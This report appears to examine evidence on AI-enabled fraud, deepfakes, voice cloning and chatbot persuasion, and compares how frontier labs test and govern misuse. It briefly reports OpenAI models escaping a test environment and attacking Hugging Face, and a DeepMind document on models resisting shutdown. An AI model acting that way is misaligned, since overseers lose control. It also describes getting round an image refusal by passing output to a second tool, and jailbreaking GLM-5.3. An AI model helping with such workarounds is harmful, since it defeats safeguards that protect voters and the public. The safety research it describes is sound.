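The best evidence that quality matters comes from *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, an Irish study in which Gillian Murphy and colleagues asked a first-year student to make deepfakes of politicians with tools that anyone could find online. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that 6 percent of the 443 participants who read a fake story as text "remembered" the event, compared with 14 percent for audio or video and 25 percent for a deepfake made with a paid service. The effect on voting intentions was less consistent. The paid deepfake reduced people's willingness to vote for Simon Harris by 23 percent and the audio alone by 31 percent, while the fakes of Mary Lou McDonald had no effect.

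### Whether people can spot the newest fakes

None of those experiments used a video generator from 2025 or 2026. Researchers have tested whether people can recognise clips from recent generators, but those tests don't measure whether the clips change beliefs.

In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 American adults 18 silent clips each of everyday health, nature and entertainment scenes (*Sure Enough to Share?*, 2026). Half were real and half came from OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants classified 62.5 percent correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They had no strong tendency to answer "real" or "AI", so they mistook roughly three or four in ten of the AI clips for real ones. The researchers had chosen the AI clips partly for their realism, so the average AI video online may be easier to spot. Participants who were overconfident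 in judging individual clips were also more willing to share them.

In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) found similar overall accuracy, 60 percent, among 87 people who each judged 36 clips. Participants recognised 79 percent of the AI clips animated from a still picture, but only 43 percent of those Veo 3 made from a written description. There were only six clips for each method, and the methods used different software, so the gap may come from the method, the software or the choice of scenes. Sarfraz and colleagues also report a bias toward assuming that clips were AI-made. Their averages don't support this, since participants called 36 percent of the real clips fake and 43 percent of the AI clips real.

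Viewers did better in older tests. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 2,215 people, who were right at least 80 percent of the time. The drop from 80 to about 60 percent may not be due only to better generators, because the older tests used speeches by well-known politicians, whose manner and opinions give viewers more clues than a stranger cooking dinner does.

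Better generators remove flaws that could make older fakes less believable. In three experiments, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, found that distortions and the visible flaws of deepfakes can lower a video's credibility. But real footage with a false caption never had such flaws, so better generators add realism mainly where no suitable footage exists.

### Cloned voices

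Realism makes a much bigger difference for voices. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, the service used for the fake Biden phone calls, which offers cloning from $5 a month. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether both were the same person. The typical listener answered "same person" 83 percent of the time when one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, compared with 11 percent when the clips were of two different people whose voices a program had matched for similarity.

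The gap of roughly 70 points is the largest advantage of AI over a low-tech alternative in any of these experiments. A cheap clone of a victim's daughter's voice would usually pass for her, while a scammer who happens to sound like her rarely would. The comparison probably overstates the advantage, because the matched speakers weren't trying to imitate anyone and the listeners were calm strangers, not frightened parents. But a parent knows the real voice far better than these listeners did.

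Another 300 listeners, judging one clip at a time, recognised 61 percent of the clones and 67 percent of the real voices. In a second study of low-cost cloning, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, listeners tended to label clones as human. Training may not help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, a short course changed listeners' brain responses to AI speech but didn't make them better at telling it from human speech.

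Voice cloning is simple AI use, since an inexpensive service can produce these results. The experiments suggest that AI adds a great deal to phone impersonation, but they give no reason to think that the newest models add much more.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Experiments in which language models argue with people are much larger. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports experiments with 76,977 British adults recruited between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a set position, and rated the statement again. The average effect was 9.4 points, measured against the ratings of people who had no such conversation.

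The researchers varied several things at once, which allowed them to estimate how much each contributed.

| Change | Gain in persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o of about the same size | 3.5 |
| A second model to pick the most persuasive reply, added to downloadable models | 2.3 |
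| The same addition to the laboratories' own models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalising the argument | 0.4 |

Model size affected persuasiveness less than the training developers did after the initial training. The two versions of GPT-4o differed only in this later training, and the gap in persuasiveness between them was twice the gain expected from a tenfold increase in computing power. Among models that developers had trained in their own ways, size had no reliable effect.

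The second model scored at least twelve possible replies at each turn. With its help, a version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a laptop went from about 6 points to about 9, matching the GPT-4o of August 2024. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited resources could build highly persuasive systems outside the big developers' safeguards. That is plausible, but the scoring model was a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 conversations. Someone without access to a leading lab's model would need a substitute, as well as the conversations.

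The models persuaded mostly by making many factual claims. The number of claims in a conversation explained 44 percent of the differences in persuasion between the experimental conditions, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. The claims didn't have to be true. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that checkers rated accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. However, telling a large Llama model to invent information made it less accurate and no more persuasive.

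### People against chatbots

These results don't show how a model compares with a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared the two in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people to persuade and models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human persuaders, who worked for cash prizes, were ordinary online workers, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters and professional canvassers. The AI beat the ordinary workers by 8.2 points, the tournament's best by 5.6, the debaters by 4.6 and the canvassers by 5.9.

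The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They improved slightly, by an amount that could be chance, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The gap disappeared only when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, which cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The advantage therefore came from how much the AI could write, although the experiment can't separate the effects of length and speed.

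This study compared AI with no AI. It pooled models from several leading laboratories and included no small downloadable model, so it doesn't show how much of the 4 to 8 points depended on the newest abilities.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions after chatting with a model. Persuasive chats raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points over neutral chats in the first experiment and by 19.7 points in the second. The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Arguing with facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the weakest of eight strategies for getting signatures, though the eight differed by only 7.5 points. The chats mainly changed the opinions of people who disagreed, but mainly got signatures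 from people who already agreed.

In the last of the experiments against human experts, the AI also raised more money than canvassers from a British fundraising firm. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average.

Most of the persuasive effect wears off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people five to ten months after their conversations with AI and human persuaders. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months. A two-point shift after ten months is still notable for one conversation with a median length of 14 minutes, but a campaign would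 have to keep people talking to achieve a larger lasting effect.

### Phishing, personal details and volume

Phishing experiments measure something closer to fraud. Heiding and colleagues ran two and counted how many recipients clicked a link in an email. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), 19 to 28 percent of the control group clicked, compared with 30 to 44 percent when GPT-4 had written the email and 69 to 79 percent when people had written it using a set of design rules called the V-Triad. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), they divided 101 participants into four groups. Generic scam emails got clicks from 12 percent, emails by human experts and fully automated AI emails each got clicks from 54 percent, and AI emails that a person had checked and improved got clicks from 56 percent.

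Part of the change between the two experiments probably comes from different participants and emails, because the experts' own rate fell by at least 15 points, about as much as the AI's rose. The second experiment is therefore weaker evidence than many readers assume that AI caught up with experts within a year. It also had only about 25 people in each group, so the margin of error on a rate of 54 percent is roughly 20 points either way.

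The difference between 12 and 54 percent is too large to be chance. The automated system searched for information about each recipient and found accurate, useful details in 88 percent of cases, while the generic emails were the same for everyone. Personal details seem to matter far more here than in political conversations, where they added 0.4 points, probably because a policy argument can be equally good for any listener, but an email about a project convinces only someone who works on it. The experiment can't confirm that personal details made the difference, because the personalised emails may also have been better written.

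How much AI adds to phishing depends on what the attacker would have done otherwise. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 targets and can afford to have an expert write to 50 of them. At the rates in the 2024 experiment, those 50 emails would produce 27 clicks and generic emails to the other 950 would produce 114, or 141 in total. If AI wrote personalised emails to all 1,000, there would be 540 clicks, 399 more, even though its emails were no better than the expert's. An attacker with only 50 targets would get no more clicks by using AI and would save only the expert's fee.

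So AI mostly adds volume, which comparing one email with another doesn't measure. The chatbots' advantage over debaters within a conversation also came from quantity, and chatbots can hold thousands of conversations at once. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), which draws on interviews in India and Taiwan, similarly reports that AI helped people there mainly by saving effort, as when they translated material or evaded detection. It also reports that Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious to avoid legal trouble.

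The only comparison of newer and older models in the phishing experiments is the shaky one between the two years. The 2024 models already matched experts, and downloadable models have caught up with them, so automated phishing of this kind now counts as simple AI use.

### Outside the laboratory

All of these experiments hold constant the things that usually decide whether a deception works, starting with attention. Participants in the chatbot studies were paid to take part. Those in the 2025 experiments could leave after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average. Few people would spend that long arguing about housing policy with a stranger who contacted them online. The petition study identifies engagement, rather than the choice of argument, as the likely bottleneck.

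The experiments also fix how many people see a fake, because every participant in a group sees it once. Most real fakes reach almost nobody, and a few reach millions. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how much it persuades each of them. A deepfake and a false caption that work equally well per viewer could therefore do very different amounts of harm if one spreads further. AI may sometimes help a falsehood spread, as EDMO's monthly lists suggested, but none of the experiments tests this. For phishing, the number of people who see the message depends on the spam filter.

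Trust in the source is harder to reproduce in an experiment. The people in the persuasion experiments were strangers to each other, and a message from a friend can be unusually effective, so the AI's lead over strangers may not extend to persuaders the audience already knows. Workers in scam compounds spend weeks building that kind of trust before they mention money. A chat of a few minutes can't imitate this, so experiments may understate what AI can do for a patient fraudster.

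Detection tests can also overestimate or underestimate how well people spot fakes in real life. Participants who know that some clips are fake look for flaws they would miss while scrolling, so their accuracy is probably too high. They can also become suspicious of true stories. In the Irish experiment, 76 to 78 percent of participants identified the fake stories when asked, but a third also called a true one fake. Outside experiments, however, viewers can read the comments or a correction. Dan found that a journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the damage from fake videos and sometimes removed it.

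Finally, the stakes in these experiments are low. Participants lose nothing by clicking, signing a petition takes a minute, and the donation came out of a £1 bonus. Researchers can't let anyone wire their savings to a criminal, so even the voice-clone experiments, with their 70-point gap, measure how often listeners accept a voice, not how often they would pay.

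## What frontier laboratories test for and guard against

Before releasing a model, laboratories also run misuse evaluations, which measure how much it could help someone do harm. A bad result can delay the release or limit who gets access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a document listing the harms they treat this way, almost all of which are rare disasters, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The companies handle fraud, fake election pictures and sexual images mainly through usage rules and account bans.

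### Harms with a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tests for three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each ability has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. For example, a model reaches High for weapons if it helps people with only basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat, and helps meaningfully more than the tools of 2021 did. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development.

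OpenAI sets thresholds for a harm only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must also be severe, "net new", and either immediate or irreversible. Net new means that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.

Fraud might meet the last of these criteria, since AI lets scammers send far more convincing messages than they could in 2021, but the losses are too small to meet the severity threshold. Victims reported about $21 billion in losses to the FBI's complaint centre in 2025, including losses that didn't involve AI. The threshold of "hundreds of billions" is at least nine times that. Counting unreported losses and losses in other countries would narrow the gap, but one model could be responsible for only part of them.

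Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds in four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and AI research. The company can release a model that reaches a threshold to the public only after an internal review judges the remaining risk acceptable. In April 2026 it added a lower level for weapons attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the lower level but criticizes the framework for still relying on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

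Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) addresses catastrophes such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Its thresholds cover help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems that could sabotage the institutions relying on them, and the automation of research. It has no threshold for cyberattacks, the kind of misuse most likely to depend on frontier models, although Anthropic's strongest models have extra safeguards against hacking.

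Anthropic's thresholds are also less able to stop a release than they once were. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the policy originally committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment with plans it expects to carry out regardless of what other developers do, and with more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It now aims to follow the full recommendations only where it is confident that competitors are doing the same.

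| Harm | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Threshold | No threshold | Threshold |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| AI that evades human control | Research only | Threshold | Lower-level threshold |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Removed in 2025 | No threshold | Exploratory threshold |
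| Fraud, impersonation, sexual images | Other policies | Other policies | Other policies |

None of the three frameworks requires a test for the harms in the last row. OpenAI mentions social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or access), but as part of an attack that a model carries out by itself. It treats that ability as a subject for research and sets no separate threshold for it.

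The companies judge their models against old baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, Google DeepMind compares its own with having no generative AI, and Anthropic, in its threshold for new weapons, assumes a world with only the best models of 2023. A model can therefore cross a threshold even if a free, downloadable one already gives the same help. The companies consider such alternatives later, when they decide how strong the safeguards must be. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do and how often related incidents have happened. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, as long as it says so publicly and stays more protective than the competitor.

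### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion was one of OpenAI's tracked categories until April 2025. The old Critical threshold, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, required a model to be able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI gave several reasons for removing the category. It already prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views, and it investigates influence operations. It thinks many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, such as records of where a picture came from, and it has supported state legislation on these in Florida and California. It also said that persuasion doesn't meet its definition of severe harm.

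Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, found the argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepts that society has to respond to persuasive AI, but denies that this excuses OpenAI from tracking it. He also asked the company's model o3, which recommended keeping persuasion at least as a research category, though a chatbot's answer is weak evidence about its maker's policy.

The main disagreement is over what counts as severe. OpenAI measures severity in deaths and dollars, so an election swung by AI would count only if it also led to enough deaths or financial losses. Later experiments support part of each position. AI models out-persuaded professional canvassers and elite debaters, which suggests that the ability is real and partly new. But the effect shrank to about two points within five to ten months, far short of an ability to convince almost anyone. Models were therefore a long way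 from the old Critical threshold, and removing it did little harm. It would be harder to dismiss a lower threshold for models that could reliably swing a close vote.

OpenAI still holds that society should adapt. Its policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) lists deepfakes and content provenance under resilience to a changing world, and frontier models and the protection of young people under safety.

Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that adds harm on a severe scale. A representative told Axios that the company had developed a new set of tests for this (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

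Google DeepMind (2026) described the method of one such study. Researchers measure participants' attitudes, randomly assign them to material without AI, a model not explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model that is, and then measure their attitudes and behaviour again. The company looks at how often a model tries to manipulate people and whether it succeeds. Like most of the persuasion experiments, the study doesn't compare new models with older ones.

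Google DeepMind still calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. It recommends only moderate security for models that reach it, because manipulation does harm more slowly than a weapon and society can defend itself. The definition covers only changes that happen while someone interacts with the model, so a chatbot that spent weeks grooming someone for investment fraud might qualify, but a deepfake advert or a cloned voice on the phone would not.

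### The European code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy the code and a California law, covers all four. OpenAI had removed manipulation from its Preparedness Framework about a year earlier, and its definition now explicitly includes influence operations and election interference.

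However, manipulation has returned without a threshold, whereas OpenAI sets three tiers of ability for each of the other risks. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release usually deals with influence operations better than testing beforehand. The misuse reports partly support this, because the operators mostly asked ChatGPT to edit, translate and draft, and a test would find nothing alarming in a model that can edit an article. The weakness of monitoring is that it begins only after the model is available.

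Severe harm in this document includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a much lower bar than in the Preparedness Framework. Fraud would still rarely reach it, since even the Arup case cost about $26 million.

### What OpenAI tests before a release

Companies describe their tests of a model in a system card, a safety report they publish with it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the first model the company rated Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

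Because of the rating, OpenAI encrypted versions of the model, monitored all internal work in which it used tools, and paused projects that didn't comply. Before the launch, OpenAI planned to give a group of testers first access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions, but it still released the model itself to the public. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, had pointed out that the company hadn't yet specified any. In August 2026, two weeks before the release, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The title refers to an incident in which OpenAI's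 models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) still uses the three categories of the 2025 framework. It has separate sections on tests for High biological, Critical biological, Critical cyber and High AI research ability. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra received a Critical rating for cybersecurity and High ratings in the other two categories.

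Biological testing is the most thorough. OpenAI's evaluations cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to releasing it, and use versions of the model that almost never refuse, to find out what a determined attacker could extract. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, three weeks before the model's release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of versions with all, some and none of the biological safeguards. An early version without the separate filters rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused all of them. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw was in a second line of defence.

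OpenAI tests for everyday harms differently. The GPT-6 Astra card describes a set of difficult conversations based on real use, which the company runs without its outer filters to count how often the model's replies stay within its policies. The model did as well as its predecessor or better in every category. The company reports that the model handles requests to commit fraud more safely when it acts as an agent, and it tests separately how the model treats users under 18, including on sexual content. Its tests against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, cover biology, violence and hacking.

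The biological tests measure how much a model could help an attacker, while the tests for everyday misuse check whether its answer was acceptable, which reveals much less about harm. A model could pass every test of fraud refusals and still help workers in scam compounds, because their requests to translate and polish messages look like ordinary work.

The layout of OpenAI's card gives a rough idea of its emphasis. About six of the first 70 pages cover everyday harms and tests on images that users send in, and about 50 cover whether the model behaves as intended and whether people can monitor it. The chapter on the three tracked categories follows. No heading in those 70 pages names fraud, impersonation, elections or sexual images. Anthropic and Google may divide their attention differently.

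### Fake election images in 2026

The Brennan Center has tested chatbots' everyday safeguards from outside the laboratories. Between February and August 2026, its researchers gave six chatbots false election claims, drawing on the profiles and posts of people who deny election results. All six refused to endorse the claims, even under pressure, though they made some factual mistakes. Claude, for instance, rejected the idea that one bribed worker could rig an election, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

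Safeguards on images were much weaker. All six image generators produced fake election images, such as a person stuffing ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. The center repeated the test in October, a few weeks before the midterms. One company had improved significantly, two had made convincing fakes easier to produce, and the rest had changed little, according to EconoTimes. The table shows the three that changed most, as described by Ahmed, a researcher on the project.

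| Tool | First tests | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasional realistic fakes | Cartoons instead of realistic images |
| Gemini | Images with a visible watermark | More realistic images, no visible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |

The results show how the tools respond to the center's prompts, but not how often ordinary users ask for such images or how many voters saw them. They also show that the weakness was partly a choice, because OpenAI fixed most of it within months. In the spring, a fast version of ChatGPT removed a "fictional" label from a fake Homeland Security memo when the researchers asked, while a slower version refused. By October, the fast version drew a cartoon and the slower one refused outright.

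People can also get around one company's safeguard with another company's tool. When the researchers asked Runway, a video and image company, for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, its tool drew ordinary letters instead. They uploaded the result to Gemini and asked it to replace the letters with ballots, and it did. An ordinary photo editor could probably have done the same, so Runway's refusal mainly added a step. Extra steps can reduce misuse, as when Grok's sexualised images dropped after X limited access, but they have the most effect on people who act on a whim.

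### Watermarks and provenance labels

Watermarks and provenance labels are meant to help people recognise AI images. A watermark is part of the picture itself and can be visible or hidden. A provenance label is a record attached to the file that describes where the file came from, and many companies use a common standard for these labels, C2PA.

In 2026 Gemini dropped its visible watermark, which would have warned anyone who saw the picture, and kept an invisible one that only people with the right tool can detect. These tools can work, as OpenAI's did on the fake video of the bear cub's rescue. But most viewers will never check, and many who do may simply ask a chatbot.

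Asking a chatbot whether an image is AI-generated is currently a bad idea, because most chatbots in the Brennan Center's tests failed to recognise even images they had made themselves. After a Californian law began requiring companies to attach provenance data to the images they generate and to offer free public detection tools, the center tested the chatbots again, and they still failed. The hidden marks in the images may still have worked, because the chatbots may not have been connected to the tools that read them.

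Platforms could check content for everyone. Meta says it uses C2PA and other signals to label AI material it detects. But the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, reviewed six platforms before the midterms and found that they had shifted some election oversight from professional fact-checkers and safety teams to automated systems and users. It also found that the companies disclose little about how they test their AI features.

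Marking AI content can address only part of the problem. People who run open-weight models on their own machines can leave the marks out. Low-tech manipulation has no AI mark, and a genuine photograph with a false caption could carry an authentic provenance record. AI content accounted for 16 percent of the fact-checking articles in EDMO's monthly figures, so even a perfect label on every AI image would not address most of the falsehoods that fact-checkers handle.

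### What is known about spending and staff

Published tests are a poor guide to how laboratories spend their money. Investigating and banning accounts may take many people but fill only a few pages of a report, while a single biological evaluation can fill a chapter. Laws also influence what companies publish. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy Californian and European rules on catastrophic and systemic risks.

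The few figures available are incomplete. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. That is a large overhead, but the monitoring OpenAI describes in the GPT-6 Astra card looks for misbehaving models, not users who run scams.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this and said that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all report to its head of safety. These are the three tracked categories of its framework. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), both sides agree that senior staff within existing teams now hold these responsibilities, and nobody appears to have lost a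 job. OpenAI did not say in its statement how many staff work in these areas or how many investigate scams and influence operations.

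## What the comparison implies for the laboratories' priorities

The leading laboratories test most thoroughly for disasters that haven't happened, while most recorded misuse is fraud, impersonation and fake images. Some researchers think the common harms deserve more of the laboratories' effort. Whether they are right also depends on how likely the disasters are and how much of the common harm a laboratory could prevent.

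### The case for common harms

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers mention when they publish models on Hugging Face, and those listed in 43 academic and industry frameworks, with 869 cases from the AI Incident Database. Malicious use made up 22 percent of the cases, 17 percent of the risks in the frameworks and 4 percent of the developers' mentions. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15 percent of the cases.

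The 4 percent figure is weak evidence about OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, because anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face. About 85 percent of the risk sections there contained nothing of substance, mostly because the developer had left the template blank. The gap between the frameworks and the cases is only five points. There is also no reason why the two should match, since a count of mentions doesn't measure effort and a count of cases doesn't measure severity.

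Other proposals concern safety tests. Marchal and colleagues suggested that their cases could help developers design evaluations closer to real misuse. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* points out that evaluations usually judge each reply separately, so a chatbot can make a child emotionally dependent over several weeks without any single reply breaking a rule. A scam that takes weeks to build trust could pass these evaluations for the same reason. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists fraud and non-consensual sexual images, along with weapons and cyberattacks, among the kinds of misuse that outside auditors should examine.

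*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that tests before release miss harm that builds up over months, and that companies test for a typical adult user. It proposes that outsiders keep monitoring models after release, as drug regulators do with medicines. This would help with chatbots that harm their own users, but it would do less about fraud against older people, because the scammer is the user and the older person may never use the model.

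These proposals don't mention that safeguards against common harms can be tested on real cases. A laboratory that adds a safeguard against fraud can compare the cases before and after and learn whether it worked, but it can't do this for a disaster that has never occurred.

Kapoor and Narayanan draw a different conclusion from similar evidence. They look for remedies outside AI because the election deepfakes they studied would have been cheap to make without it. The finding that most deception is low-tech can therefore support either more or less work by the laboratories on everyday misuse.

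### What four quiet years can show

None of the misuse recorded in the four years since ChatGPT's release comes near OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If such disasters happen independently at a constant average rate of *r* a year, the probability of seeing none in four years is e^(−4r), which falls to 5 percent when *r* is about 0.75. At 95 percent confidence, four years without a disaster therefore rule out only rates above about three disasters every four years. Ruling out a rate of one disaster a century would take about 300 years without one.

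The rate probably isn't constant either, because the models have changed so much. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattack programs from start to finish by itself. If the danger began only then, the relevant record covers just eight months, and the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.5 disasters a year.

The same record is also compatible with a rate of one disaster in a million years, so it justifies neither alarm nor calm. Simple formulas for rare events don't solve this problem. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary disaster and one imaginary quiet year to the four quiet years on record. This gives (0 + 1) / (4 + 2), or a one-in-six chance of disaster next year, but nearly all of that estimate comes from the imaginary disaster.

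*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* accordingly treats catastrophic risks as something to assess alongside incident statistics, not to derive from them. One way to assess such a risk is to break it into parts that can be estimated from evidence. If, for example, five groups a year seriously tried to kill thousands of people with a biological weapon, and a model raised each group's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, the model would add about 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a successful attack. These numbers are invented, but police and intelligence services know something about how many groups try, and controlled trials can measure how much further people get with a model than without one.

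The second part is harder to measure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that predicting real-world harm from test results remains difficult, and that companies often don't look closely enough at how much their models add to what people can do. Failed and interrupted attacks are also useful evidence, and hacking has many more of them than biology. For example, the Axios article *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the security company Dream found an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents. Estimates of a hacking disaster can therefore draw on incident records, while estimates of a biological one must rely mainly on tests.

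Alarm can also be dismissed too early. In the autumn of 2026 Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview for anyone to download. A comparably capable Chinese model, GLM-5.3, had been downloadable for over a month, and little seemed to have changed. A wave of critical software flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely defends his argument but admits to being nervous about it. He sees a faster version of existing trouble rather than a new kind of disaster. By the formula above, a month with no events would rule out only rates above about 36 events a year.

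### Safeguards or low demand

Low observed misuse may also mean that safeguards are working. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its two most capable models, which have extra protections, while attackers used its less protected ones. A company that relaxed its safeguards because it saw little misuse could therefore see misuse increase.

Counts of refused requests would help to show whether a type of crime is rare because laboratories refuse to help with it or because few people want that help. If a laboratory refuses many such requests, the demand exists, but if it refuses almost none, its refusals can't explain why the crime is rare. The counts would be imperfect, because some criminals expect a refusal and never ask, while students and novelists ask innocent questions that look dangerous.

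Changes in a safeguard give better evidence. Grok produced fewer images after X restricted its public account, which shows that many people had used it because it was easy to reach. A laboratory could run a better-controlled test by applying a new fraud filter to a random half of its accounts and comparing how many in each half it later linked to scams. But it couldn't responsibly loosen a biological filter to see what happened.

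Models with weak safeguards offer another way to test whether safeguards hold back criminal use. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, got past the safeguards of the later GLM-5.3 in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against protected Claude models. If criminals now adopt GLM-5.3 in large numbers for attacks that Claude refuses to support, safeguards had been holding back existing demand. Checking this would require knowing which model attackers used, which most reports of attacks don't state.

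For some harms, safeguards can't explain why most cases don't involve AI. All six image generators in the Brennan Center's first tests produced fake election images, yet most election falsehoods didn't involve AI. If people can easily make AI fakes but mostly use something else, either demand for the fakes is limited or older methods work just as well.

### What a laboratory can't reach

No laboratory can stop someone from putting a false caption on a real photograph. Even if every laboratory had blocked every AI-generated fake, 84 percent of the fact-checking articles in EDMO's monthly series would have been unaffected, as would about 96 percent of the losses reported to the FBI, if the FBI's labels are right. A single laboratory could prevent only part of the remainder.

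The FBI's 4 percent is a small share, but it amounts to $893 million. Laboratories also have more influence over some harms than over others. They have more over sexual images, as X's restrictions on Grok showed, and over scams whose workers rely on ChatGPT for their messages, even if the victim never sees an AI fake.

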